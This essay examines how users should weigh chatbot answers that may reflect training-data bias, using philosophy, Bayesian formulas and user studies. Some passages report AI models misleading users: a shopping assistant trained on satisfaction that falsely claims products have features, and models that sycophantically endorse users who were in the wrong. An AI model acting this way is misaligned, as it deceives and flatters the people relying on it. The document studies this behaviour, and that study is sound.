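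A second difference is that models have less contact with the world. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages without seeing the islands they write about. They argued that a system with access only to the form of language, like the octopus, has no connection to what the words are about. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, leaves open whether a model's words have meaning and asks how its errors could be discovered. His example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." If a calibrated laboratory test produced it, people could find a mistake using standard weights, logs and later results. If a model wrote it because such numbers are common in laboratory reports, nothing about the sample affected the number, even if it happens to be right.

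Reynolds still sees some value in text, because people have spent centuries correcting what they write about the world. The concept of fever, for instance, became more useful as doctors adjusted thermometers, thresholds and records against one another. A model trained on the corrected writing can inherit some of those corrections, provided they survive the selection of text and the later training. It can't learn this way about changes that happen after its training ends, or about facts that nobody wrote down. Search, sensors and the ability to run code can supply some of what is missing, and Reynolds predicts that each will help only with tasks that need it. Asking a model to check its answer for consistency, for example, may catch a contradiction but won't turn up a missing record. He presents this prediction as a hypothesis for experiments to test.

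The harshest objection is that models have no concern for truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined "bullshit" as talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. Several philosophers have argued that chatbots fit this definition because they produce whatever text is likely or convincing. Fisher (2024) partly agrees. To avoid assuming that a model has attitudes, she counts it as bullshitting when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the content is true. She argues that models can bullshit but don't have to. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave her a detailed account of how John Major, the former British prime minister, once fell into a pond in front of photographers. A month later, it replied to the same prompt that there was no record of any such incident. She took this as a sign that the system had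 begun to check its output, though a single example can't establish what had changed.

Fisher also observes that the most likely words are often true. A source can therefore be informative even if it is indifferent to truth. People rely on a thermometer, which has no concern for truth, because its reading depends on the temperature. A person's concern for truth matters to a listener largely because it tends to make what the person says depend on the facts, and other mechanisms can do that too.

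Training can also weaken this dependence. *The Polite Liar* (2025) blames training with human ratings, which it says rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone, "none of which encode truth". That is too strong, since raters notice some errors, but it may hold where they cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measured how far this can go. They had a language model act as a shopping assistant for users who wanted a product with a certain feature, and they controlled what the model knew about the cheapest item. The results for Llama-3-8b, a small open-weight model, show how often it claimed that the item had the feature, before and after training that rewarded user satisfaction:

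| What the model knew about the feature | Claimed it was there, before training | Claimed it was there, after training |
|---|---|---|
| It was there | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| It was missing | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |

Before this training, a "yes" from the model was good evidence that the product had the feature. Afterwards it was poor evidence, because the model usually answered "yes" either way. A "no" was still informative, because the trained model gave that answer in 25.8% of cases where the feature was missing and only 1.2% of cases where it was present. So the debunking argument nearly succeeds against the trained model's "yes" but fails against its "no".

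The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the products, to estimate what it represented as true. They define a "Bullshit Index" as

BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the probability the model gives a statement in these questions and whether it asserts the statement to the user. An index of 1 means that the two are unrelated. A consistent liar would score close to 0, because its claims would still depend on what it took to be true, only in reverse. On the researchers' interpretation, training had left the model's picture of the facts mostly intact and made it less committed to reporting them. The models in this part of the study were small, and the reward was for immediate satisfaction, so the percentages are no guide to today's leading chatbots. They do show that indifference to truth comes in degrees and depends on how developers train a model,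 which makes it a poor ground for dismissing all chatbots together. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, objects to the label on practical grounds as well, arguing that in universities it gets in the way of efforts to reduce the harms of AI.

### Four questions for a chatbot

The debunking argument does very differently on different questions.

Suppose a user asks for 17 × 24 and the chatbot gives 408. Its training text contains a lot of correct arithmetic, and developers can also train models on problems whose answers a program checks. Nobody gains from a wrong answer, and there is no popular misconception about what 17 × 24 equals. A model multiplying two twelve-digit numbers without a calculator might well make a mistake, but it would most likely be a slip, not a bias. Pointing out that the answer came from training data would be a poor guide to such mistakes. The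 user can check either answer with a calculator.

Next, she asks whether antibiotics cure a cold, and the chatbot says that they don't. She can trace how this answer depends on the facts. If antibiotics did cure colds, trials would have shown it, medical guidance would recommend them, and the text that models learn from would be different. The model would then have answered differently, even though it has never examined a patient. This reasoning works less well for a medicine that regulators withdrew last week, and it doesn't work at all for whether her own sore throat is bacterial, unless she gives the chatbot a test result.

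The third question is whether her city should cap rents. Part of this is factual, such as whether caps reduce building, and research could in principle have corrected what people write about that part. Another part is how much to favour current tenants over people who will need a home later, and it is unclear what a correct answer to that would be. If chatbots from two equally competent developers gave opposite verdicts after learning from much the same text, the user would be in Cohen's position. At least one developer's choices would have shaped its chatbot's verdict, and she would have no independent reason to prefer either verdict.

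She should therefore give a chatbot's bare verdict on rent caps little weight. She can assess the arguments it offers on their merits, whatever caused the model to produce them, but she can't see which arguments it left out. Sometimes the chatbot gives no verdict at all. When Liang and colleagues looked at answers to political questions, the most common fault they found was vague wording, such as "many experts say", that avoids a firm claim.

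Finally, she asks whether the company that made the chatbot handles its users' data responsibly. The company has an interest in the answer and controls both the chatbot's later training and the instructions it receives, which gives her the kind of independent reason for doubt that Vavova's principle requires. This does not prove that the chatbot favours the company, because a company that fears looking self-serving might train its model to be harsh about the company. Still, a favourable answer would be unsurprising whether or not the company deserved it. An unfavourable answer deserves more attention, for the same reason that the shopping assistant's "no" did. This reason for doubt applies only to answers that affect the company's interests, and not to, for example, the year in which the company was founded.

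### Testimony or instrument reading?

Philosophers disagree about whether relying on a chatbot's answer is more like relying on testimony, as when a neighbour tells you that the library is closed on Mondays, or on an instrument, such as a fuel gauge. The choice between these views affects how much trust a user should start with.

People who study human testimony disagree about that starting point. Anti-reductionists hold that people may presume what others tell them is true unless they have reason to doubt it. Reductionists think a hearer needs the same kind of support for believing a speaker as for any other belief, such as evidence that the speaker is usually right. If chatbots give testimony and the anti-reductionists are correct, the user may accept the answer about coal until she finds a specific reason not to.

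But a chatbot may not be able to give testimony at all. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) argues that only a cooperative speaker can make assertions. To assert something is to invite others to believe it, and a person who makes an assertion can usually be asked to explain it or take the blame. If a chatbot's answer comes with no such invitation or accountability, the presumption in favour of human speakers may not apply to it.

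On the instrument view, trust has to rest on a record of past performance. A fuel gauge works because the amount of fuel causes the reading, and drivers have learned that it does so dependably. On this view, objecting that a chatbot gives an answer only because of its training data is like complaining that a thermometer shows 20 degrees only because of how the factory calibrated it. The complaint is true, but what matters is whether the factory calibrated it well for the temperatures you want to measure. A chatbot, however, doesn't measure a single quantity, so the user needs a separate record for each kind of question.

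Several philosophers have looked for something in between. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as a form of make-believe. He argues that its output is literally meaningless but that users can still learn about the world by pretending it means something, and he compares this to how scientists learn from instruments. Freiman (2024) proposes a category of "AI-testimony" for output that expresses a claim, is produced and delivered by a machine with no other human directly involved, and seems to the user like something a person would say. An invented court case can meet all of these conditions, so classifying output as AI-testimony doesn't imply that it is reliable. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) finds both of the older categories inadequate and recommends a classification that doesn't depend on the properties of the AI.

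A user can decide how far to trust an answer without settling this dispute. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) takes two conditions from work on human testimony and applies them to AI without attributing beliefs or intentions to it. The system must be competent enough to produce well-supported claims, and its output must suit the needs of the people who depend on it, including their need to evaluate it in practice. A figure for deaths per unit of electricity better meets the second condition if it comes with a source and a statement of which deaths it includes, because the user then has something to check besides the chatbot's record.

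### When two chatbots agree

One way to check a chatbot's answer is to ask another chatbot the same question. How much this helps depends on whether the two are independent. Two sources are independent on a question if, once you know the truth, learning what one said tells you nothing more about what the other will say. Two people who watched an accident from different windows may be close to independent, but two who read about it in the same newspaper are not, even if both are honest.

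Suppose two chatbots each get 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right. If their errors are independent, both will be right on about 64 questions and both wrong on about 4. They agree on about 68 questions and are right on 94% of those. Now suppose they learned from much of the same text and are both wrong on 16 questions. They then agree on 92 questions but are right on only 83% of those, hardly better than one chatbot alone. Comparing answers would expose about 16 of the first chatbot's 20 errors if the errors were independent, but only 4 with this much overlap. A disagreement is still useful because it shows that one of the two is wrong.

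Independence also depends on the kind of error. Chatbots from rival companies may share a misconception that is common on the web, but they are less likely to share a bias in favour of one of the companies. This makes a competitor's chatbot a better check on the question about user data, though the competitor has interests too. Asking the same chatbot twice may reveal that it is unsure, but a misconception it learned from its training data will probably appear both times.

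A check is worth more if it doesn't rely on the same text. The user could check the sum with a calculator, and the coal answer against the original counts of deaths and electricity produced. If both chatbots search the web and cite the same page, she has one source, and she would do better to open it than to ask a third chatbot.

The user's own opinion may not be independent either. Suppose years of news coverage of reactor accidents have convinced her that nuclear power is deadlier than coal. If a chatbot trained on the same coverage agrees with her, its agreement adds little evidence. If it answers that coal is deadlier, despite having been trained on that coverage, she has more reason to look at the figures.

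## How much should a possibly biased source be discounted?

Suppose a user guesses that 50% of households in her city rent, and a chatbot tells her that 70% do. She suspects the chatbot is biased, so she doesn't want to adopt its figure outright, but it probably has more information about housing than she does. A standard statistical model for how far she should move toward 70% treats her guess and the chatbot's figure as two measurements of the same quantity, each with errors that follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve.

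In this model, m is her own estimate and s is its standard deviation, roughly how far off such estimates of hers tend to be. The chatbot's report, r, is the truth plus a bias plus a random error with standard deviation e. She doesn't know the bias exactly, but she expects it to be b, and u is the standard deviation of her uncertainty about it. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is then

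m + w × (r − b − m), where w = s² ÷ (s² + e² + u²).

She subtracts the expected bias from the report, then moves a fraction w of the way from her own estimate to the corrected figure. The expected bias affects only the subtraction, while her uncertainty about the bias affects only w.

Suppose s = 10 and e = 5. If she is sure that the chatbot has no bias, w is 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8, and her new estimate is 66%. If she knows that its estimates are 5 points too high, perhaps because so much writing about housing concerns big cities, she treats its 70% as 65%. The weight is still 0.8, and her new estimate is 62%. She loses no information, because she can subtract a bias whose size and direction she knows.

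Now suppose she thinks the chatbot is biased but doesn't know in which direction. She expects a bias of zero on average, with an uncertainty of, say, 10 points. The weight she gives its report falls to 100 ÷ 225, or 0.44, and her new estimate is about 59%. She can't correct the report without knowing the direction of the bias, so she applies a blanket discount by giving it less weight.

### When the assumption is wrong

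Each of these estimates is the best one if her assumption about the bias is right. Suppose instead that the chatbot's figures really run 5 points low, a bias of −5. Over many questions of this kind, her mean squared error is

(1 − w)² × s² + w² × (e² + (real bias − b)²).

The first term comes from the part of her own error that she keeps, and the second from the part of the chatbot's error that she takes on.

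| What the user assumes | Weight w | Estimate after a report of 70 | Mean squared error if the real bias is −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bias of −5 (correct) | 0.8 | 70 | 20 |
| No bias | 0.8 | 66 | 36 |
| A bias of unknown direction | 0.44 | 59 | 41 |
| A bias of +5 | 0.8 | 62 | 84 |
| Nothing (she ignores the chatbot) | 0 | 50 | 100 |

A user who is right about the size of a chatbot's bias but wrong about its direction increases her error by correcting for it. Correcting for a bias of +5, for example, reduces her error only if the real bias is above +2.5.

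The blanket discount also does slightly worse here than assuming no bias. With these numbers, it does better only when the real bias exceeds about 6 points in either direction. When the bias is smaller, relying more on her own guess adds more error than avoiding the bias removes. Ignoring the chatbot is better than taking it at face value only when the bias exceeds about 11 points.

A discount is the right response if biases are as large as she fears. If they vary from question to question with a standard deviation of 10, her mean squared error averages 56 with the discount and 84 without it. More specific knowledge would reduce her error further. It would fall to 38 if she learned that the biases were all upward, with an average of 8 points and a standard deviation of about 6, and to 20 if she knew each bias exactly.

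How much to discount a source also depends on which topics the bias affects. If a chatbot is 10 points off, in an unknown direction, on one topic in ten and unbiased on the rest, taking all its figures at face value gives a mean squared error of 26. Applying the discount to every topic raises the error to 38, while applying it only to the affected topic lowers it to 24.

An assumption of bias is useful only if it includes a topic, a direction and a rough size. "It only says that because of its training data" includes none of these. "It probably overstates how common renting is, because people write more about big cities" includes a topic and a direction, and a user could roughly estimate the size by looking up a few small towns.

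### Sources that are easy to interpret

Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, study a version of this problem in which people choose whose opinion to consult. Each person's opinion mixes evidence with a "perspective", the view they held before seeing any evidence. A listener who knows the perspective can remove its influence, however far it is from her own. If she doesn't know it, her uncertainty adds to the noise in the opinion. Her choice of source therefore depends on how well she understands its perspective, not on how much she disagrees with it.

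Their example is election polling, where a small poll with a known lean can be more informative than a larger one with an unknown lean. In the terms used above, a pollster known to be 20 points too high on average, with a random error of 10, adds a variance of 100. A pollster with a random error of 5 and an unknown bias with a standard deviation of 10 adds 125. The first is more useful, even though its published figures are usually much further from the truth.

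People also learn a source's perspective by consulting it, so in this model they tend to return to familiar sources even when others are better informed. That habit makes sense while the perspective stays fixed, but less so with a chatbot, whose perspective can vary with the user and change whenever the developer updates the model or its instructions.

People do not always correct for a source's bias, even when the correction is easy. In an experiment in *Using Other People's Opinions* (Rudiger, 2013), 66 students in Madrid estimated the chance of drawing a black ball from a cage of ten. They could see six of the balls. The other four were either all black or all white. An "expert" had a cage with the same four balls, and had drawn a sample from it before making an estimate. The expert's six visible balls could differ from the student's, which made the expert's estimate biased from the student's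 point of view. Students saw both sets of six, so they only had to subtract the difference. If the expert had two more black balls, for example, the expert's estimate was 20 percentage points too high for the student.

The larger the bias, the less weight the students gave the expert's estimate, although they could have removed the bias completely by subtracting it. Difficulty with the subtraction does not seem to explain this, because subtracting a large bias is no harder than subtracting a small one. However, the discount didn't lower their scores. The experts' estimates were so noisy that a student who copied them would have scored worse than one who used only the known odds. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people dislike biased advice, but it doesn't show that this dislike leaves them worse off.

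### Limits of the arithmetic

The formula also requires the user to know her own accuracy. If she believes that her guesses are typically off by 5 points when they are really off by 10, she gives an unbiased chatbot a weight of 0.5, and her mean squared error is 31 instead of the 20 she could have achieved. *Context of advice* describes people's tendency to give advice less weight than they should as a robust finding. Someone who already underweights advice and also assumes that the chatbot is biased discounts it twice.

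The formula also uses the same w whether the chatbot says 55% or 95%. A very unexpected figure might mean that the chatbot has misread the question or invented a number, in which case the user should give it less weight than the formula recommends. The formula assumes that her errors and the chatbot's are independent, which they may not be. And many answers are arguments or yes-or-no claims, which cannot be averaged.

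### Judging a source by whether it agrees

The discussion so far has assumed that the user has some idea of how biased the chatbot is. Often she can't check this, and can only compare its answers with what she already believes. This can be reasonable. If a stranger tells you that the Earth is flat, you should conclude that the stranger is unreliable rather than change your mind about the Earth's shape.

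The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of this inference in 2003. A source is either reliable, in which case it always reports the truth, or unreliable, in which case its answer has nothing to do with the truth. Let h be the probability that the user gives a claim before she hears it, t the probability that the source is reliable, and a the probability that an unreliable source would make the claim anyway. When the source makes the claim, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

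new belief in the claim = h × (t + (1 − t) × a) ÷ (h × t + (1 − t) × a),

new trust in the source = h × t ÷ (h × t + (1 − t) × a).

Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance that coal has caused more deaths than nuclear power per unit of electricity. She thinks a chatbot is 60% likely to be reliable, and that an unreliable one would be equally likely to give either answer. When the chatbot says that coal is deadlier, her belief that it is rises from 20% to 50%, but her trust in the chatbot falls from 60% to 38%. If a second user also starts with 60% trust but is 80% sure that coal is deadlier, the same answer raises his belief to 94% and his trust to 71%.

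Neither user has made a mistake in reasoning. But a correct answer has left the first user trusting the chatbot about half as much as the second does, and she will give its next answer less weight.

This model can also include a suspected bias, and the direction of that bias matters here too. If the first user thinks that an unreliable chatbot would blame coal 90% of the time, the answer raises her belief only to 40%, and her trust drops to 25%. If she thinks that it would blame coal 10% of the time, the same answer raises her belief to 80% and her trust to 75%.

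People seem to reason roughly like this. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), participants read claims such as "One of the best remedies against a severe cough is valium", from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. They revised their opinion of the source according to how expected the claim was, and they gave claims more weight when they considered the source reliable. The scenarios were short and invented, with little else to go on, so people may rely less on how expected a claim is when they know the source well.

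Complete trust in evidence is apparently rare. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) cites an experiment by Hu in which 95% of participants behaved as though they were not fully confident in the information. The paper also shows formally that this uncertainty alone can produce a kind of confirmation bias. A person who doubts a source and updates by Bayes' rule will give more credit to news that fits what she already believes, even if she has no wish to be proved right.

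### When disagreement starts to count as support

In a related model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, a source can also be worse than random. Trust is the expected probability that the source's report is right. A report is evidence for its claim when trust is above one half, and evidence against the claim when trust is below one half.

Suppose a user thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, starts with 67% trust in the source, and hears the source assert the claim three times, each time from fresh evidence. Under the equations and starting distribution in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019), the first report raises her belief to 18% and lowers her trust to 55%. The second raises her belief to 21% and lowers her trust to 47%. Her trust is now below 50%, so the third report lowers her belief to 19%. This would happen even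 if the claim were true and the source had been right all three times.

Part of the problem is that she takes a shortcut by revising her belief and her trust separately after each report. She forgets that they depend on each other, because if the claim is true, the source has been right all along. Had she reconsidered all three reports together, her belief would have risen steadily to 31%. But she would have to remember every report and redo the whole calculation each time, which few people could do.

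Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used simulations to test whether people's beliefs become more accurate when they adjust their trust in a source according to whether its reports match their beliefs. Each simulated person received ten reports from one source. Some adjusted their trust in this way, while others kept it fixed at 66%. The two groups ended up about equally accurate, but when the source was clearly better than chance, those who adjusted their trust did slightly worse. They did somewhat better if they knew beforehand how often claims of that kind were true.

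When von Sydow and colleagues connected 50 simulated people in a network, those who adjusted their trust reached the truth faster at first. But some groups then split into camps with opposite beliefs, each treating the other's reports as evidence for its own side. The simulated people had no motive to prefer one answer, so this kind of polarisation doesn't require stubbornness or party loyalty.

### How a small lean can select the wrong source

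The users in these examples started with a mistaken belief about a single claim. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, ask what happens when someone's own impressions lean slightly in one political direction across many topics. They measure accuracy as the correlation between a source's reports and the truth, and lean as the correlation between its errors and the conservative position. (A negative lean is liberal.)

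Their user never learns the true answers. On each topic she forms an impression of her own, from reasoning or experience, and compares it with what the source says. Over time she learns how strongly the two are correlated. She knows that her impressions are rough, but she assumes that they don't lean either way, so she attributes all of the correlation to the source's accuracy. Because her impressions are rough, even a perfect source would match them only weakly, and she therefore treats a weak match as a sign of high accuracy. In the end, the accuracy that she attributes to the source is

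true accuracy + (her lean × the source's lean) ÷ her own accuracy.

Suppose a person's own accuracy is 0.2 and her conservative lean is 0.1, so that politics accounts for only 1% of the variation in her impressions. One source is neutral and has an accuracy of 0.7, while another has an accuracy of 0.5 and a conservative lean of 0.5. Her impressions have a correlation of 0.14 with the neutral source and 0.15 with the conservative one. When she divides both by her own accuracy, the neutral source seems to have an accuracy of 0.70 and the conservative one 0.75, so she chooses the less accurate source. An equally accurate source with a liberal lean of 0.5 would seem to have an accuracy of only 0.25.

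If ignoring every source gives a mean squared error of 1, relying on the conservative source gives her an error of 0.81, while the neutral one would have given her 0.51. She chooses the worse source because her lean is large relative to her accuracy. If her accuracy were 0.8, the same lean would make the conservative source's accuracy look like 0.56, and she would choose the neutral one. The danger is therefore greatest on topics people know little about, which are also topics they are likely to ask a chatbot about.

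The same process distorts how she perceives bias. Her impressions tend to match the conservative position, and she thinks they are unbiased, so she concludes that conservatives are right more often than not. A neutral source doesn't share this tendency, so it seems liberal to her. With the numbers above, she would estimate the neutral source's lean at 0.40 in the liberal direction, and the conservative source's lean, which is really 0.5, at only 0.14. A user with an equally small liberal lean would see the neutral source as conservative. If these two users both complained about the same chatbot, we would learn more about their leans than about the chatbot's.

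Consulting more sources does not necessarily help. Gentzkow and colleagues show that someone who sees several sources with different leans may combine them in a way that suits her own lean, and can end up further from her opponents than if she had used only one. If she is also unsure how accurate her own impressions are, she may take their agreement with the sources as evidence that she is a better judge than she thought. If every available source is neutral, however, people on both sides come to trust the most accurate one and no longer disagree.

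This mathematical argument assumes that users are certain their own reasoning is unbiased. Its conclusions still hold if users allow for a small bias in themselves, but someone who seriously considered that she might be the biased one would be less likely to make the same mistake. Some evidence fits the argument. The Benton Institute's *Biased News Media or Biased Readers?* summarises an experiment in which the people who most distrusted the news media tended to be the most biased judges of news content. That correlation doesn't establish which came first, since distrust might also lead people to more partisan sources. The argument also doesn't imply that perceived bias is always imaginary, and the audits discussed earlier found real political slant in several chatbots.

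A user can escape the circle by checking a source against outcomes instead of her own impressions. Von Sydow and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test, whose reliability people can establish by seeing who turns out to be pregnant. In the formula, confirmed answers have an accuracy close to 1 and no lean, so the accuracy she attributes to the source is close to its true accuracy. She could check the chatbot's figures on renting against a census in this way, but there may be no such record for her question about rent caps.

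## What do users think a chatbot's answers are based on?

People who can't check a chatbot's answers against outcomes have to rely on some idea of how it works. Researchers call this a folk theory, an informal and often half-conscious explanation that guides how a person uses a technology. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that researchers and policymakers have folk theories too, because "folk" describes the kind of explanation and not the person's expertise. "It only says that because of its training data" can be a folk theory, since people can say this without any idea of what training involves.

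Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, analysed focus groups in which laypeople discussed how chatbots work. The participants had theories about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, how it uses that knowledge, what characteristics it has, and what users can expect of it. They built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own conversations with chatbots, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. Each of these methods can mislead people. For instance, someone who hears "machine learning" might conclude that correcting a chatbot once will stop it from repeating the mistake to anyone else. The participants' theories also shaped how they used chatbots.

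### Looking up, following a script or guessing words

Focus groups show what kinds of theories people hold, but not how common each one is. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, and Punya Mishra's *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses the data. Only 39% knew that AI systems learn to write from huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers wrote down rules for writing. The user who blames the training data therefore understands more than most people do. Even fewer knew what happens when someone asks a question. Their answers matter because each theory would lead a user to expect different mistakes:

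| What people think the chatbot does | Share | Mistakes this would lead them to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Missing or outdated entries, the same for everyone |
| Guesses which words come next, from patterns it learned | 28% | Common misconceptions and plausible inventions |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | The scriptwriters' slant |
| Passes the question to a person who writes the answer | 6% | That person's opinions and slips |

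Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the right answer and 44% choosing the database. Mishra worries that people who imagine a database will trust what they read too much. That is plausible, but the poll did not test whether these people accept more wrong answers. Some of them may also have been thinking of chatbots that search the web, and the "guessing words" answer leaves out most of what post-training does. A clearer problem is that people who imagine a database have no reason to expect a chatbot to invent a court case or change its answer depending on who asks. Only 51% of respondents knew that AI "hallucination" means making things up.

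People with better theories of how chatbots work seem to have more realistic expectations. In *GenAI-101*, a survey of 568 undergraduates, students often overestimated what chatbots could do, but those who knew more about how generative AI works made more accurate estimates. This is only a correlation, and strong students may both know more about AI and make better estimates. A crude theory can also be reassuring. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined people's concerns about privacy and security when chatbots connect to other services. People had simpler ideas about third-party services than about the chatbot company's own, and they trusted the third parties more.

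Many users also explain a chatbot's answers in terms of motives they think it has. In interviews in the United States and India for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, people lacked words for how chatbots process information and used human ones such as "thinking". In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, participants attributed intentions, goals and social motives to the model. These explanations affected whether they blamed the model, its designers or themselves.

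Experience changes how people explain an odd answer. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) cites a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of reactions to nonsensical replies. People with a background in computer science, or a lot of practice with language models, treated such a reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had chosen to give it, which unsettled them and made them afraid of AI in general. In effect, the novices mistook a random error for a sign of a hidden motive, which would be a reason to doubt every answer instead of just the odd one.

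### Can people see bias in training data?

People who suspect that a chatbot's training data are biased might think they could tell by looking at the data. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), by Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar, tested this with a simpler system than a chatbot. The researchers showed 769 people prototypes of an AI that supposedly recognised emotions in faces, along with pictures from its training data.

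Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes the three experiments. In the first, the happy faces in the training data were white and the unhappy faces were Black, so a system could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion. In the second, some participants saw training data with only white faces, happy and sad. The third had equal numbers of Black and white participants and used five sets of pictures: happy white and sad Black faces, happy Black and sad white faces, only white faces, only Black faces, and a set in which race and emotion were unrelated.

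The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. In each experiment, most noticed no bias. Black participants in the third experiment were more likely to notice it than white participants, but often only when the unhappy faces were all Black. People mostly began to notice bias when the system itself performed unequally, for example by misreading Black faces but reading white faces correctly.

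Sundar concludes that people failed to see the link between race and emotion "even when it was staring them in the face". Participants' answers to the question about equal treatment don't fully establish that, because some may have noticed the pattern without realising that a system would learn from it. Either way, they could not infer the bias from the data. Judging a system by its performance instead is sensible, since wrong answers are what harm people, but it only works if users can see the errors. Participants saw Black and white faces together, whereas a chatbot user normally sees one answer at a time.

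Other signs of good data can raise trust without being evidence of fairness. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a sample of labelled faces from a similar system's training data. Half the participants saw labels that were all correct, and the other half saw labels that were only 50% correct. Seeing all-correct labels raised people's rating of the data's credibility by about three points on a seven-point scale. Some participants then saw the system classify four faces. In one version it got all four right, and in another it got both white faces right and both Black faces wrong.

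Among people who saw no results, those who thought the data credible rated the system's competence and reliability at about 5.6 out of 7, and those who did not rated them at about 3.4. People who saw biased results for four faces gave a rating of around 3.6 whatever they thought of the data, so good labels no longer raised it. But even in this group, those who found the data credible were still more willing to act on the system's advice.

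The biased system was also wrong about half of the faces, while the unbiased one made no mistakes, so some of the lost trust may be a reaction to inaccuracy and not to bias. Correct labels also don't show that a dataset is representative, since every label could be right in a collection that contains only white faces. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias*, a 2024 experiment with 597 people, found that signs of racial diversity, either in the pictures or among the people who labelled them, were associated with higher expectations of fairness and more trust. This raises a similar concern, because a diverse team can still mislabel pictures or train a system badly.

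Nobody can show users all the text a chatbot was trained on, so the practical alternative is to describe it in general terms. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, in *AI talking science*, tested this with 508 people who got information about nanoparticles in sunscreen from a chatbot. A disclaimer that the training data were uncertain had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information.

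### When agreement looks like neutrality

People often take an answer to be neutral because it agrees with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was at fault. Voters had found all of these posters at fault, but the models endorsed their actions in 51% of cases on average.

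In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those who received endorsement were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also had more trust in the chatbot's competence and integrity. Across this and two other experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, people frequently described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

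This fits Gentzkow and colleagues' model, in which people mistake agreement for accuracy. But the bias here is towards the user rather than a political side, so someone watching for political slant would have no reason to notice it.

In another experiment, 801 participants imagined themselves in one of these conflicts and read a reply that supposedly came from either a person or an AI. Those who thought it came from an AI rated its quality lower and trusted it less, scoring its integrity about one point lower out of seven. But a sycophantic reply affected their judgement of who was right as much as it affected those who thought a person had written it. The reply had a stronger effect on people who saw its source as objective. However, Cheng and colleagues measured this perception and did not control it, so some participants may have called the source objective because it had convinced them.

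The experiments compared endorsing replies with critical ones. They included no neutral reply because people tended to read attempts at neutrality as approval, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who had been right, so some people who became more confident may have had good reason to. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of distorted judgement because Reddit users had agreed that the person was in the wrong.

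### Searching for bias and seeing examples of it

In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to test whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. In 551 conversations, participants often failed to uncover the problems they expected. On average, they rated the chatbot more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found a problem.

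Failing to find bias in a chatbot is evidence in its favour only to the extent that the test would have exposed a real bias. Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot has a bias that matters to her, and that an unbiased chatbot would pass her test. Finding nothing should lower her estimate to 9% if her questions would expose the bias 90% of the time, but only to 44% if they would expose it 20% of the time.

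Lay users' checks for problems in a chatbot's answers seem to be mostly superficial. University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* reports that participants looked for obvious problems, such as political favouritism or instructions for crimes, and could easily overlook subtler social bias. They also took a professional tone, quick replies and the mere presence of citations as signs of reliability. Users can't find some biases on their own. For example, if a chatbot answers older and younger people differently, each user sees only one version.

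The rise in trust among people who did find problems is harder to justify, though someone who expected serious faults might reasonably be reassured by finding only minor ones. Comparing ratings from before and after also can't show how much of the change came from searching for bias and how much from spending time with a helpful chatbot.

Trust changed in the opposite direction when researchers supplied the examples. For *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), Gaba, Wall and colleagues interviewed 25 people about stories that ChatGPT had written from nearly identical prompts. The prompts differed only in the main character, who was "a person", a man, a woman or a non-binary person. Men in the stories tended to pursue careers, women showed more emotion, and the lives of non-binary characters revolved around their identity. Readers can see this pattern by comparing several versions, but someone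 who asks for a single story would miss it.

Participants trusted ChatGPT's ethics and performance less after the interviews. Most of the drop was among people who had reported a medium knowledge of AI bias, while trust hardly changed among those with little or extensive knowledge. Gaba and colleagues suggest that the middle group knew enough to recognise bias but not enough to put it in context. This finding is tentative because the study divided 25 people among three levels of knowledge. The researchers also caution that participants may have lowered their ratings because they thought the interviewers expected it.

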